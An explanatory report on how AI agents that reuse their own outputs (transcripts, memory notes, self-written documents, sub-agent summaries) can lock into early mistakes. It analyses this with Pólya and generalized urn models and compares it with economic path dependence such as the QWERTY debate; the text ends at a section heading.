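# Lock-in when AI systems reuse their own outputs as context

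## How an AI system's outputs become its later inputs

An AI system reuses its own outputs when text it wrote earlier becomes part of its later input. Chatbots do this with the conversation so far, programming assistants with their notes, and search-based systems whenever they retrieve a page that a model wrote. The practice is useful and now hard to avoid, but it can also feed an early mistake back to the system as if it were information. If the system is then very unlikely to abandon the mistake on its own, even when a better answer is available, it is in lock-in.

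A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network connect to one another. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes inference as the use of a model after training. The weights don't change during inference, so any information specific to the task has to reach the model through its context, the text it receives before it produces its next output. A context can hold a question, instructions, files and, very often, text the model wrote a few minutes earlier.

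An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes into the context, and the model chooses again. Contexts have a size limit, so many agents also store records outside the model, called memory, and retrieve them in later tasks. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is similar: a search step places documents in the context, and the model answers from them.

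Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the agent's loop as two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ; θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π, with weights θ, receives a new input x, its goals g and whatever the retrieval step R fetches from memory M, and produces an action a. The update step U then rewrites the memory using that action, the environment's response o and any score r. Each action thus affects the memory used for later actions, so one bad entry can affect many later steps.

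Suppose an online shop shows some customers yesterday's prices, and its owners ask an agent to find out why. The fault is in a nightly job that copies new prices into the database but skips some products. The shop also has a cache, which stores recently fetched pages to reduce the database's work, and a broken cache could produce stale prices too. After reading one log file, the agent makes a reasonable but wrong guess and writes "the fault is in the cache".

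### Four routes back into the context

The shortest route is the transcript of the run. Every step adds the model's reasoning, its action and the result, and the software sends the accumulated record back to the model for the next step. To begin with nobody selects anything, and guesses go back along with facts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, describe an agent whose invalid command failed silently; it treated the step as done and kept issuing commands that depended on it. (A model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors, which researchers call self-conditioning.)

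Selection starts when the transcript nears the size limit. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how the company's programming agent, Claude Code, handles this. The model summarises its own history, keeping architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool outputs. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. In the cache note, "The fault is in the cache" looks like a finding about an unresolved bug, while the log lines behind it are raw tool output, so the summary may well keep the conclusion and drop the evidence needed to check it. The transcript itself is normally not used after the run ends.

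A model's notes can outlast a session. Claude Code begins each session with a fresh context, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge from one session to the next. The user writes instructions in one kind, and the model writes notes for itself in the other. These notes may contain build commands, preferences and "debugging insights". The model decides what to save by judging whether it would help in a future conversation. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at the start of every session.

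Developers who build their own agents can also give them a memory. The standard prompt in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, so the agent reads its old conclusions before it looks at any new evidence. A note lasts until the agent, a person or a clean-up rule deletes it. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that have not been accessed for a long time, which removes forgotten notes but would leave a wrong note in place if the agent reads it regularly. Other systems store whole transcripts of past tasks, or general rules that a model has drawn from them, and a stored rule can keep affecting new tasks long after the run that produced it.

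A document collection becomes a third route only if the system writes to it. In ordinary RAG, people fill the collection and the model only reads it. In *Bidirectional RAG*, Chinthala (2025) built a system that also adds its own answers to the collection if they pass automatic checks. The retrieved documents must support the answer, its citations must point to documents the search returned, and it must not nearly duplicate something already in the collection. Across four sets of questions, the search found a close match for 20% of queries with a fixed collection, 41% when the system added only answers that passed the checks, and 70% when it added every answer.

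That is a weaker case for filing everything than it sounds, because a wrong answer on the right subject also counts as a close match. The citation accuracy score fell, however, from 58 out of 100 with the fixed collection to 33 with checks and 17 without them. The study was small, with one small model and 500 queries per set, and Chinthala did not test how such a collection changes over a long period. Accepted documents stay until somebody removes them, and Chinthala considers a polluted collection difficult to clean. The open web works in much the same way, but without a single gatekeeper. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a substantial share of the references that models cite is AI-generated. Some of these may be self-authored references, which are documents that the same model wrote from its own earlier answer.

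Agents also read messages from other agents. A lead agent can split a job among sub-agents, each with its own context. A sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, by Anthropic's account, often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. The sub-agent chooses what to include, and the lead agent doesn't see what was left out. If a sub-agent reports that the fault is in the cache, the lead agent gets that conclusion without the log file, and it appears to come from a second party. The message lasts as long as the recipient's transcript, or much longer if it goes into a shared memory.

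The same sentence can become a later input by all four routes. The agent rereads it during the run and saves it as a note that night. The agent then includes it in an incident report, which the shop's support chatbot uses to answer customers, and in a briefing for a second agent, which starts work on the cache.

### What the cache note changes

In the first run, the note is already in the agent's context when it picks its next test. It clears the cache and reloads a product page. The price is correct, so the cache appears to be the cause. But the nightly job had not skipped that product, so the price would have been correct even without clearing the cache. Comparing the database with the supplier's price list would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the agent doesn't try it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how language models go wrong when diagnosing cloud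 services, gives a very similar example in which the model immediately settles on high memory usage and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts.

The choice of test also limits the evidence. An agent that suspects the cache opens the cache's code and searches its logs, so it finds only evidence about the cache, and in real software some of that will look odd. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observed this narrowing when it tested agents on 120 real bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The report for one bug, from a system named ZooKeeper, emphasised "quorum" behaviour, and agents often narrowed their search to the quorum folder early on. The faulty file was outside that folder, so keyword searches could no longer find it, and the agents reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis. *Beyond Fault Localization*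 (2026) describes an agent that focused on an advertising service that was always noisy, and never looked at the database layer, where the fault was.

The first few files an agent opens matter a great deal to where its run ends up. Of the 124 runs that Jiang and colleagues traced, only 26 ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened. Eighty runs succeeded, however, and in 71 of those the agent had opened a relevant file early, which is a sign of good searching, not of being stuck.

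The agent then finds that cached pages expire after an hour, which is true, and wrongly records that "long expiry time explains the stale prices". Next it writes a plan to shorten the expiry time. *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) measured how much more harm a wrong idea does in a plan than in an explanation. Models had to repair two Python programs, and Skarich put a plausible but wrong idea into either the explanation of the bug or the plan for fixing it, leaving the other correct. In one program, repairs failed 22% of the time with the wrong explanation and 55% with the wrong plan. In the other, the rates were 53% and 83%. After adjusting for differences in the mix of models and wrong ideas, the gap was about 30 percentage points in both programs.

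So the cache note probably does more damage once the agent has turned it into a plan than while it is only a remark. But Skarich wrote the wrong ideas in by hand, and each trial was a single request, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop and can't show what would happen over ten.

By the tenth step, the context contains the first note, a test that seemed to agree with it, the remark about expiry times and the plan. All four depend on one guess from one log file, even though they look like four reasons to suspect the cache. If that guess is wrong, they offer very little support for one another.

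### The difference from retraining

None of this changes the model's weights. In Du's equations, the memory M has a time index but the weights θ do not. The weights do change from round to round in model collapse, a better-known problem in which models lose variety and fidelity when developers retrain them on generated text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model trains each round on a mix of human text and its own output. With no human text, the model ends up producing a single outcome. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the main findings of 2024. Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the rare cases at the edges of the original distribution disappear, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of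 replacing it.

Reusing outputs as context changes a model's behavior faster than training on them does, but the change is easier to undo. A wrong note can alter the next action without a training run. With an empty context and no stored notes, the same model behaves exactly as it did before, whereas deleting a file can't undo the training of a collapsed model.

Narrowing can happen with fixed weights too. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. Each round used only the previous output. When the model always chose its likeliest next token, most chains soon settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle. One small model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the model drew tokens at random according to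 their probabilities, the chains produced many more distinct sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that repeated processing can raise or lower diversity, depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

### Why systems reuse their outputs anyway

An agent without memory can also repeat its mistakes. Du describes a hypothetical debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the code every Monday and retries the same fix that crashed the build on Friday. Even a modest memory can help it avoid fixes that have already failed. In one benchmark that Du reviews, where later tasks depend on earlier ones, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of tasks. Agents with only a long context in place of that memory completed roughly 45%.

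Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that could retrieve transcripts of their own past attempts did better than a standard agent without them in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. In the weakest pairing, success on new tasks rose from 9% to 20%, with all weights fixed. But when the same model could retrieve both the transcripts and the rules drawn from them, it scored 7%, no better than with no stored experience.

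If the debugging agent had written "the nightly job skips some products", the next session could have started from a correct description of the problem. Notes are saved and reloaded in the same way whether they are true or false, so it is hard to keep the benefit of accurate notes without the risk that false ones will mislead later sessions.

### Persistence, variety and correction

The cache example raises at least three separate questions about reuse, so a single verdict of "good" or "bad" would be too coarse. One question is whether the error persists. The agent might still base its tests on the note after fifty steps or ten sessions, or the note's influence might fade as other findings accumulate.

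Losing variety is a separate problem from repeating an error. If the shop ran a hundred copies of the agent separately, some would check the cache first, some the database, and a few the nightly job. If they all read the same note, most may check the cache first. They would lose variety even if the note were correct, and a single run can hold on to a mistake while the other ninety-nine disagree with it.

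The last question is whether new evidence can still correct the mistake. At step thirty an engineer puts the nightly job's error log into the agent's context. The agent may drop the cache theory at once, or it may treat the skipped products as a second, unrelated problem and go back to adjusting expiry times. An agent that drops the theory after seeing one log file could still have kept it indefinitely without that file.

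## Urn models of self-reinforcement

Whether the cache note fades or takes over depends on how strongly each output affects the next and how those effects add up over many steps. Probability theorists have used urn models to study this kind of feedback since the 1920s. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding balls of different colours, and the result changes what is in the urn before the next draw. A red ball might stand for a note that lists the cache as the cause of the problem, and a black ball for a note that lists the nightly job. Urn models leave out nearly everything about language models, but they are simple enough to work out exactly when an early chance result has a lasting effect.

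### The Pólya urn

The best-known urn model is named after the mathematician George Pólya, who used it to model the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another ball of the same colour, so every red draw makes the next red draw more likely. A process is self-reinforcing in this sense when producing an output makes a similar output more likely later.

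One might expect the leading colour to run away with the urn, but on average it gains nothing. Suppose the urn holds N balls, of which R are red, so that the share of red is x = R/N. With probability x the next ball is red, and the share becomes (R + 1)/(N + 1). With probability 1 − x it is black, and the share becomes R/(N + 1). The expected new share is

x · (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − x) · R/(N + 1) = (R + x)/(N + 1) = x,

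where the last step uses R = Nx. When red leads, a red draw is more likely than a black one, but it raises the share by less than a black draw would lower it. The two effects cancel exactly. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

In a single run, the first draw moves the share of red balls from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. By the hundredth draw the urn holds 101 balls, and one more can shift the share by less than a percentage point. Each run therefore settles at its own random share. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the distribution of this final share. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black balls, the final share of red, x, follows a beta distribution with density proportional to x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour at the start, the density is flat, so a run is as likely to settle near 3% red as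 near 50%.

Two draws show why. Two reds have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blacks. Red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does black then red, so one draw of each color also has probability 1/3. In general, each sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. The probability of drawing k reds is therefore the product, 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k.

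If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the probability density of red's final share, x, becomes 2x. The probability that red ends up in the majority therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Starting with ten balls of each colour makes the first draw much less important. Red's final share lies between 30% and 70% in about 93% of runs, compared with 40% of runs that start with one ball of each colour. After a first red draw, red has only a 59% chance of a final majority. In an AI system, the starting balls correspond to the model's tendencies from training and whatever its context holds before it starts writing. A guess about the cache should therefore matter more after one log file than after twenty relevant documents.

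Pemantle notes that people in many fields have rediscovered the random limit of the Pólya urn, and that economists often call it "lock-in". Their use of the term is looser than this report's, because neither colour in the urn is better than the other.

### The urn function

In a Pólya urn, a colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of winning the next draw. A language model needn't respond to its record in such exact proportion. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, replaced the proportional rule with an urn function f. When the share of red is x, the next ball is red with probability f(x). The calculation above then gives

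expected change in the share = (f(x) − x)/(N + 1).

The share tends to rise where the graph of f lies above the diagonal y = x and to fall where it lies below. Hill and colleagues proved that if f is continuous, the share always settles at a point where f(x) = x.

A run can settle at only some of those points. If the curve lies above the diagonal to the left of a crossing and below it to the right, red's share tends to return to the crossing after a small deviation. Such a crossing is stable, and runs settle there with positive probability. If the curve crosses from below to above, small deviations grow and the probability of settling there is zero. A crossing is therefore stable if the slope of f there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. In the Pólya urn, f(x) = x, so red's share has no tendency to rise or fall and can settle anywhere. A curve may also touch the diagonal without crossing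 it. By a result in Pemantle's survey, a run can settle at such a point only from the side where the share drifts towards it, and only if that drift is weak enough.

Suppose an agent adds notes to its memory one at a time, and each new note is wrong with probability 0.08 + 0.75x, where x is the share of stored notes that are wrong. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and come from Franchini (2025), *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*. The memory is self-reinforcing because each wrong note makes further wrong notes more likely. The probability is above x when x is less than 0.32 and below x when x is more than 0.32, so the share of wrong notes tends towards 32% whether the first hundred notes were all right or all wrong. Feedback quadruples the 8% error rate, but self-reinforcement alone is not enough to preserve the effect of an early mistake.

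A system that would recover in theory can still look stuck for as long as anyone uses it, because recovery may be very slow. In this example, the memory has to grow sixteenfold before the share of wrong notes moves halfway to 32%. If the first hundred notes were all wrong, about 66% would still be wrong at 1,600 notes and 49% at 25,600. Pemantle discusses a more extreme case, due to Bernard Friedman, in which each draw adds, say, 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The share of red tends to one half, but at the growth rate Pemantle gives, the urn would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve an imbalance.

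Franchini also adds a filter that accepts 20% of wrong notes and 90% of correct ones, which lowers the settling point from 32% to a little over 2%. The drop is larger than the acceptance rates alone would suggest, because a wrong note kept out of the memory can't produce further wrong notes.

If the agent instead retrieves three notes at random and repeats the majority view, the urn function becomes f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. When 60% of the notes list the cache as the cause, the next note has about a 65% chance of doing the same. The slope at one half is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so an even split is unstable and the memory ends up with nearly all its notes on one side. Following the majority of three notes therefore amplifies whichever view is ahead, even though it seems more careful than copying one note, which is neutral.

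Franchini analyses an agent that follows the majority of three with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite view. Up to p = 5/6, the shares return to an even split. Above that value there are two stable outcomes, and chance in the early draws helps decide between them. At p = 0.9, the split settles near 85 to 15 in favour of either side. A majority can therefore sustain itself even though the other view keeps appearing.

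### Power-law reinforcement

A single family of urn functions covers weak, neutral and strong reinforcement:

f(x) = x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g).

The chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its number of balls raised to the power g. With two colours, the curve of one colour's chance against its share x crosses the diagonal at x = 1/2 with slope g. If g is below 1, that crossing is stable and the shares even out. If g is above 1, it is unstable, and the stable points are 0 and 1. The Pólya urn, with g = 1, is the boundary between these two cases.

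| g | Chance of red when 60% of balls are red | Chance of red when 90% of balls are red | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55% | 75% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | Each run settles at its own random share |
| 2 | 69% | 99% | One colour takes over |

All three rows describe self-reinforcement, since a colour becomes more likely to be drawn as its share grows. With g = 1/2, the leading colour is still more likely to be drawn next, but not by enough to keep its lead. Finding that models repeat themselves more when their context holds more repetition is therefore not enough to predict lock-in, because the outcome depends on how large that increase is.

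In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) used this rule to simulate agents settling on words for objects. Each agent chose words according to weights that grew with use. After many rounds, the weights made it almost impossible to shift an agent to another word, so the researchers sometimes replaced an agent with a new one whose weights were all equal.

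For g above 1, every draw from some point on is the same colour. Pemantle describes Herman Rubin's explanation, in which each colour has its own alarm clock. When a colour has k balls, its clock takes a random time to ring, with an average of 1/k^g, and each ring adds a ball of that colour. If the waiting times are exponential, the probability that a colour rings next is exactly the one the urn function gives it. With g = 2, the average time a clock needs for infinitely many rings is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64. One clock gets through all its rings first, and by then the other has rung only a finite number of times. With g = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, so neither clock ever finishes, and both colours keep appearing.

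One colour can win from the very beginning. With g = 2 and one ball of each colour, the chance that red wins every draw is

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × ... = π/sinh π ≈ 0.27,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The same holds for black, so one colour wins every draw in about 54% of runs. In more than half of all runs, then, the first draw, which was a fair coin toss, fixes everything that follows. From ten balls of each colour, only about one run in 4,600 goes entirely to one colour. The other runs still end in a takeover, but a later one, and the first draw says much less about who wins.

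Franchini also treats urns in which each colour has a fixed weight, which can represent quality. Suppose red is the correct answer and has twice the weight of black. With g = 1, red's share tends to 1 from any start that includes a red ball. With g = 2, red tends to take over when its share is above one third, and black tends to take over when red's share is below that. Starting from one ball of each colour, every draw is black in about one run in ten. Strong reinforcement can therefore preserve a mistake even when each correct note is more persuasive than each wrong one.

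### A coin with a hidden bias

A process with no feedback can produce sequences with exactly the same probabilities as a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Someone picks a number x uniformly at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands red with probability x and black otherwise, and flips it repeatedly. The coin never changes, and no flip affects another. For example, the urn produces the sequence red, red, black with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The coin's probability of producing it is the average of x²(1 − x) over all x between 0 and 1, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

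The explanation is that the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. In the urn, the sequences red-black-red and black-red-red also have probability 1/12. Statisticians call such a process exchangeable. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti showed that every infinite exchangeable sequence of two outcomes is equivalent to flips of a coin whose bias was chosen at random beforehand. *Exchangeable Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1985) explains that for the Pólya urn, this bias has the beta distribution given above.

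Someone who sees only the draws therefore can't tell whether they reinforce one another. The first draw helps predict red's final share, but this doesn't prove reinforcement, because later draws are just as predictive. If all one knows is that the hundredth draw was red, the chance that red's final share exceeds one half is also 3/4. Similarly, an early output may predict how a run ends because it influenced the run, or because the output and the ending both reflect a tendency the run had from the start.

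The online shop has the same problem. Suppose some of its hundred agents blame the cache in nearly every note, while others nearly always blame the nightly job. Each agent may be repeating its own first note. Or some agents may have happened to open a log file full of cache messages, and would have kept blaming the cache even without notes. More transcripts of the same kind might not distinguish between the two explanations.

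Changing the history can show whether past outcomes influence later ones. After ten draws with five reds, the urn holds six balls of each colour. If an experimenter adds twelve red balls, the urn has 18 red balls out of 24, and the expected share of red in later draws rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Writing twelve false reds into the coin's logbook doesn't affect the coin, so the expected share stays at 1/2. To test an agent, a researcher can copy a transcript, change "the fault is in the cache" to "the fault is in the nightly job" in one copy, and let both continue many times. If the continuations differ on average, the note affected them. The researcher can also measure the urn function directly by preparing records with 10%, 30% or 50% wrong notes. Experiments that insert errors into transcripts do something close to this.

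De Finetti's equivalence doesn't extend to most other urns. Hill and colleagues proved that a two-colour urn with an urn function is exchangeable only if it is a Pólya urn, its draws are independent, or every draw has the same colour. With g = 2, for example, red-red-black has probability 4% and red-black-red 5%. Given enough runs, the order of the outputs could therefore rule out a coin with a fixed bias. A hidden tendency that drifts during the run could still produce the same pattern, so editing the history remains the clearer test.

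### From balls to text

In an urn model of an AI system, each ball represents a stored output and its colour represents the type of output. Drawing a ball corresponds to producing a new output, and adding a ball corresponds to putting that output back into the context.

A predictor that reads its own outputs can be mathematically equivalent to a Pólya urn. Suppose a predictor starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees h heads in n flips. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the chance of heads on the next flip is (1 + h)/(2 + n). This is also the chance of drawing red, after h reds in n draws, from a Pólya urn that started with one ball of each colour, an identity that Franchini uses to connect urns with language models. If the predictor generates each flip at random from its own prediction and then treats it as a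 flip of a real coin, it behaves exactly like the urn. Its estimate doesn't change on average, so it learns nothing, but its confidence keeps growing. After a thousand flips it may be nearly certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Its calculations are correct, but they wrongly treat its own outputs as evidence about a coin that doesn't exist.

Evidence is mixed on how closely real language models follow this rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with a biased expectation but revise it roughly as Bayes' rule requires when the context contains flips. In urn terms, this is close to Pólya's rule with an uneven starting mix of balls. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't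 matter. They found violations and concluded that the models they tested were not Bayesian.

The size of the response varies between models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 100 coin flips, one per turn, and compared the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip with (1 + h)/(2 + n), the value after h heads in n flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. If these models responded in the same way to their own outputs, the smaller ones would resemble an urn with g below 1 and the larger ones an urn with g above 1. This is a real worry but still a conjecture, because the flips came from outside the model and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, well short of today's leading systems. The smaller models also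 responded differently when they received all the flips in one prompt, so the layout of a record can change its effect.

Unlike the record in a basic Pólya urn, a real system's record can't grow for ever. In the urn, each new ball matters less than the one before because the old balls stay. Now consider a memory that holds ten notes, where each new note copies an old one at random and the system deletes a random note to make room. The expected share of each view still doesn't change, but the steps no longer shrink, so the actual share wanders until only one view is left. A Pólya urn never loses a colour completely. If seven of the ten notes name the cache as the cause, all ten eventually do so in 70% of runs. A short memory can also make escape easier. If the model sometimes writes down a view that is not in its memory, a few such notes can shift the balance among ten notes but not among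 ten thousand. The rephrasing chains of Geng and colleagues, where each round used only the previous sentence, are the limiting case of a memory with a single item.

Text is also harder to classify than balls, which differ only in colour, because it has meaning. "The cache expires too slowly" and "the cache returned an old page" could count as two red balls, or as one claim and one observation that fits either theory. "The cache is working normally" mentions the cache but counts against the theory that it is at fault. One log line showing that the nightly job skipped a product might outweigh fifty notes. An urn function exists only if the chance of the next output depends solely on the share of each kind of output in the record, but for text the order, source and wording probably matter too. Researchers can still plot how often a model errs against the share of errors in its context, but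 one curve probably won't hold for every kind of error.

### When a record makes repeats less likely

Even the direction of the feedback can change. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in a single conversation where it could see its earlier answers. When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose 7 about 70% of the time. In a single conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time.

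Under negative feedback, producing an answer makes that answer less likely later. With two colours, the urn function then slopes downwards. If it is continuous, it can cross the diagonal only once, and only from above, so there is one stable share, and every run tends towards it whatever the early draws were.

The response depended on the kind of question, however. Vo and colleagues wrote 36 questions, four on each of nine topics, asking for a random choice, a preference, an easy fact and a hard fact. On random questions with four options, GPT-4o gave its most common answer 77% of the time in separate conversations and 29% of the time when it could see its earlier answers, close to the 25% expected by chance. On preference questions, the figure fell only from 89% to 68%. On easy facts, such as which digit is the only even prime number, it hardly changed, as if the urn function were flat.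 The same model can therefore have a falling urn function for one task and a flat one for another.

Hard factual questions are the most relevant case for entrenched errors. On a question such as the 50th decimal digit of pi, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer 68% of the time when it couldn't see its earlier answers and 39% when it could. Vo and colleagues interpret this as the model reconsidering its answers. The result is encouraging because a wrong answer didn't become fixed. But spreading guesses over more options doesn't require any new knowledge of pi, and a model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its last answer was wrong.

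The researchers compare models using the B-score, which is an answer's frequency without the history minus its frequency with it. A positive score means that the history made the answer less common. Across eight models, the average score for the favourite answer was 0.41 on random questions and 0.27 on preferences. On hard questions, counting only cases where the favourite answer was wrong, it was 0.15. One of the eight, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored −0.06 in those cases, so its wrong favourites became slightly more common with the history.

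The falling curve that Vo and colleagues found for random digits shows that a language model doesn't always become more likely to repeat what it has already written. But it is weak evidence that an agent will move away from its own mistakes, because an agent's notes rarely look like 30 answers to the same question. A note such as "The fault is in the cache" enters the next context as a finding to build on, and the request doesn't call for a different answer.

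## What counts as path dependence and lock-in

Urn models explain how an early accident can have lasting effects, but not when those effects are a mistake that someone should fix. Economists have argued about the second question since the 1980s, most often using the typewriter keyboard as their example.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes kept rearranging the keys to make jams rarer. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States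 had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon offered designs without the jamming problem, some with layouts that David considered more sensible. Even so, the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David attributed this to touch typing, which developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices owned, so each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout a little more attractive to the next office or typist. Retraining typists was expensive and changing keyboards was cheap, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. David concluded that the market had standardised too early, and on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would be recovered within ten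 days of full-time work.

### Arthur's adoption model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed mathematically how a market can settle on one technology by chance, using a model he had set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each adopts whichever of two technologies, A or B, is worth more to them at that moment. Half, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Under increasing returns, each adoption makes that technology more valuable to later arrivals.

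Suppose the natural preference is worth 5 and each earlier adopter adds 2. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 5 + 2*a* | 2*b* |
| S-type | 2*a* | 5 + 2*b* |

An S-type still chooses B when A leads by two, because that lead is worth only 4. Once A leads by three, its lead is worth 6 and everyone chooses A from then on. The same applies when B leads. Until one side leads by three, the lead is as likely to rise as to fall. If A is ahead by *d*, the chance that the market locks in to A is (*d* + 3)/6, which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one person adopts A and 5/6 when A leads by two. On average, the market locks in after nine adoptions.

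The same six people can produce three different results. If three R-types arrive before three S-types, all six adopt A. If the S-types come first, all six adopt B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets three adopters and neither is locked in.

The less popular technology can also win. Suppose 60% of arriving adopters prefer A, so a market with only A would give people more in total. B still takes over in 23% of runs, according to the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

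A locked-in market becomes steadily harder to shift. A subsidy of just over 1 wins the S-types back to B when A leads by three, and it takes more than 15 when A leads by ten. But lock-in depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. Arthur points out that two technologies can share a market if those benefits level off. In this example, nobody would ever switch if a lead were never worth more than 4.

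Arthur's adopters are separate people, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends his idea to people who delegate work to AI. In a single agent's run, each step corresponds to an adopter. Once the online shop's agent has read the cache's code, another cache test takes less work than a first test of the nightly job, which is a form of increasing returns.

### Is the outcome a mistake?

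Other economists dispute the QWERTY story. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The Navy study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 who received extra QWERTY training, and its report doesn't make clear whether the comparison was fair. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan reported in 2009 that participants in their laboratory markets never got stuck with an inferior product. This is evidence that markets can escape inferior products, but not that they always do. More recently, *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that David's article left many people with two entrenched misconceptions.

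Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that video recorders, another popular example of lock-in, are evidence against it. Sony's Betamax had the US home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that lead didn't protect it from VHS, a rival format that buyers preferred. VHS used a larger cassette, which could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977.

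Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence does no harm, because the early choice leads to a result as good as any other. For example, the shop's agent might fix the stale prices by repairing or replacing the nightly job, and its first idea may determine which it does.

In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. Suppose the nightly job keeps no log until an engineer turns on logging at step twenty. Before then, blaming the cache is a reasonable but wrong guess.

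Third-degree path dependence is a bad result that someone could have avoided at the time, or that is still worth the effort to fix. If the agent could have opened the job's log with one command from the start, its mistake is third-degree. Keeping the cache theory at step thirty is also third-degree, because the engineer had turned logging on ten steps earlier.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider only third-degree path dependence an error worth fixing, and they complain that writers often support claims of it with evidence for the two weaker degrees. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Evidence that an agent's first note affects its last one shows path dependence, but it doesn't show that the agent had a better option available.

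Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that third-degree cases are common in markets. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so everyone chooses A, although on one reading of the figures B would give everyone a higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it. They reply that people who knew about B's later payoffs, and expected more than thirty adopters, would choose B from the start. If nobody knew about those payoffs, the mistake would be at most second-degree. Third-degree lock-in therefore requires both adopters who see only their own immediate payoff and someone better informed who fails to profit from correcting them, for example by buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users.

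An agent working alone comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a market does. It chooses one step at a time, and no competitor stands to gain by pointing out that the nightly job is broken. The doubt about markets therefore applies less to agents, but the question of what information was available at the time applies equally to both.

### Order, totals and exclusion

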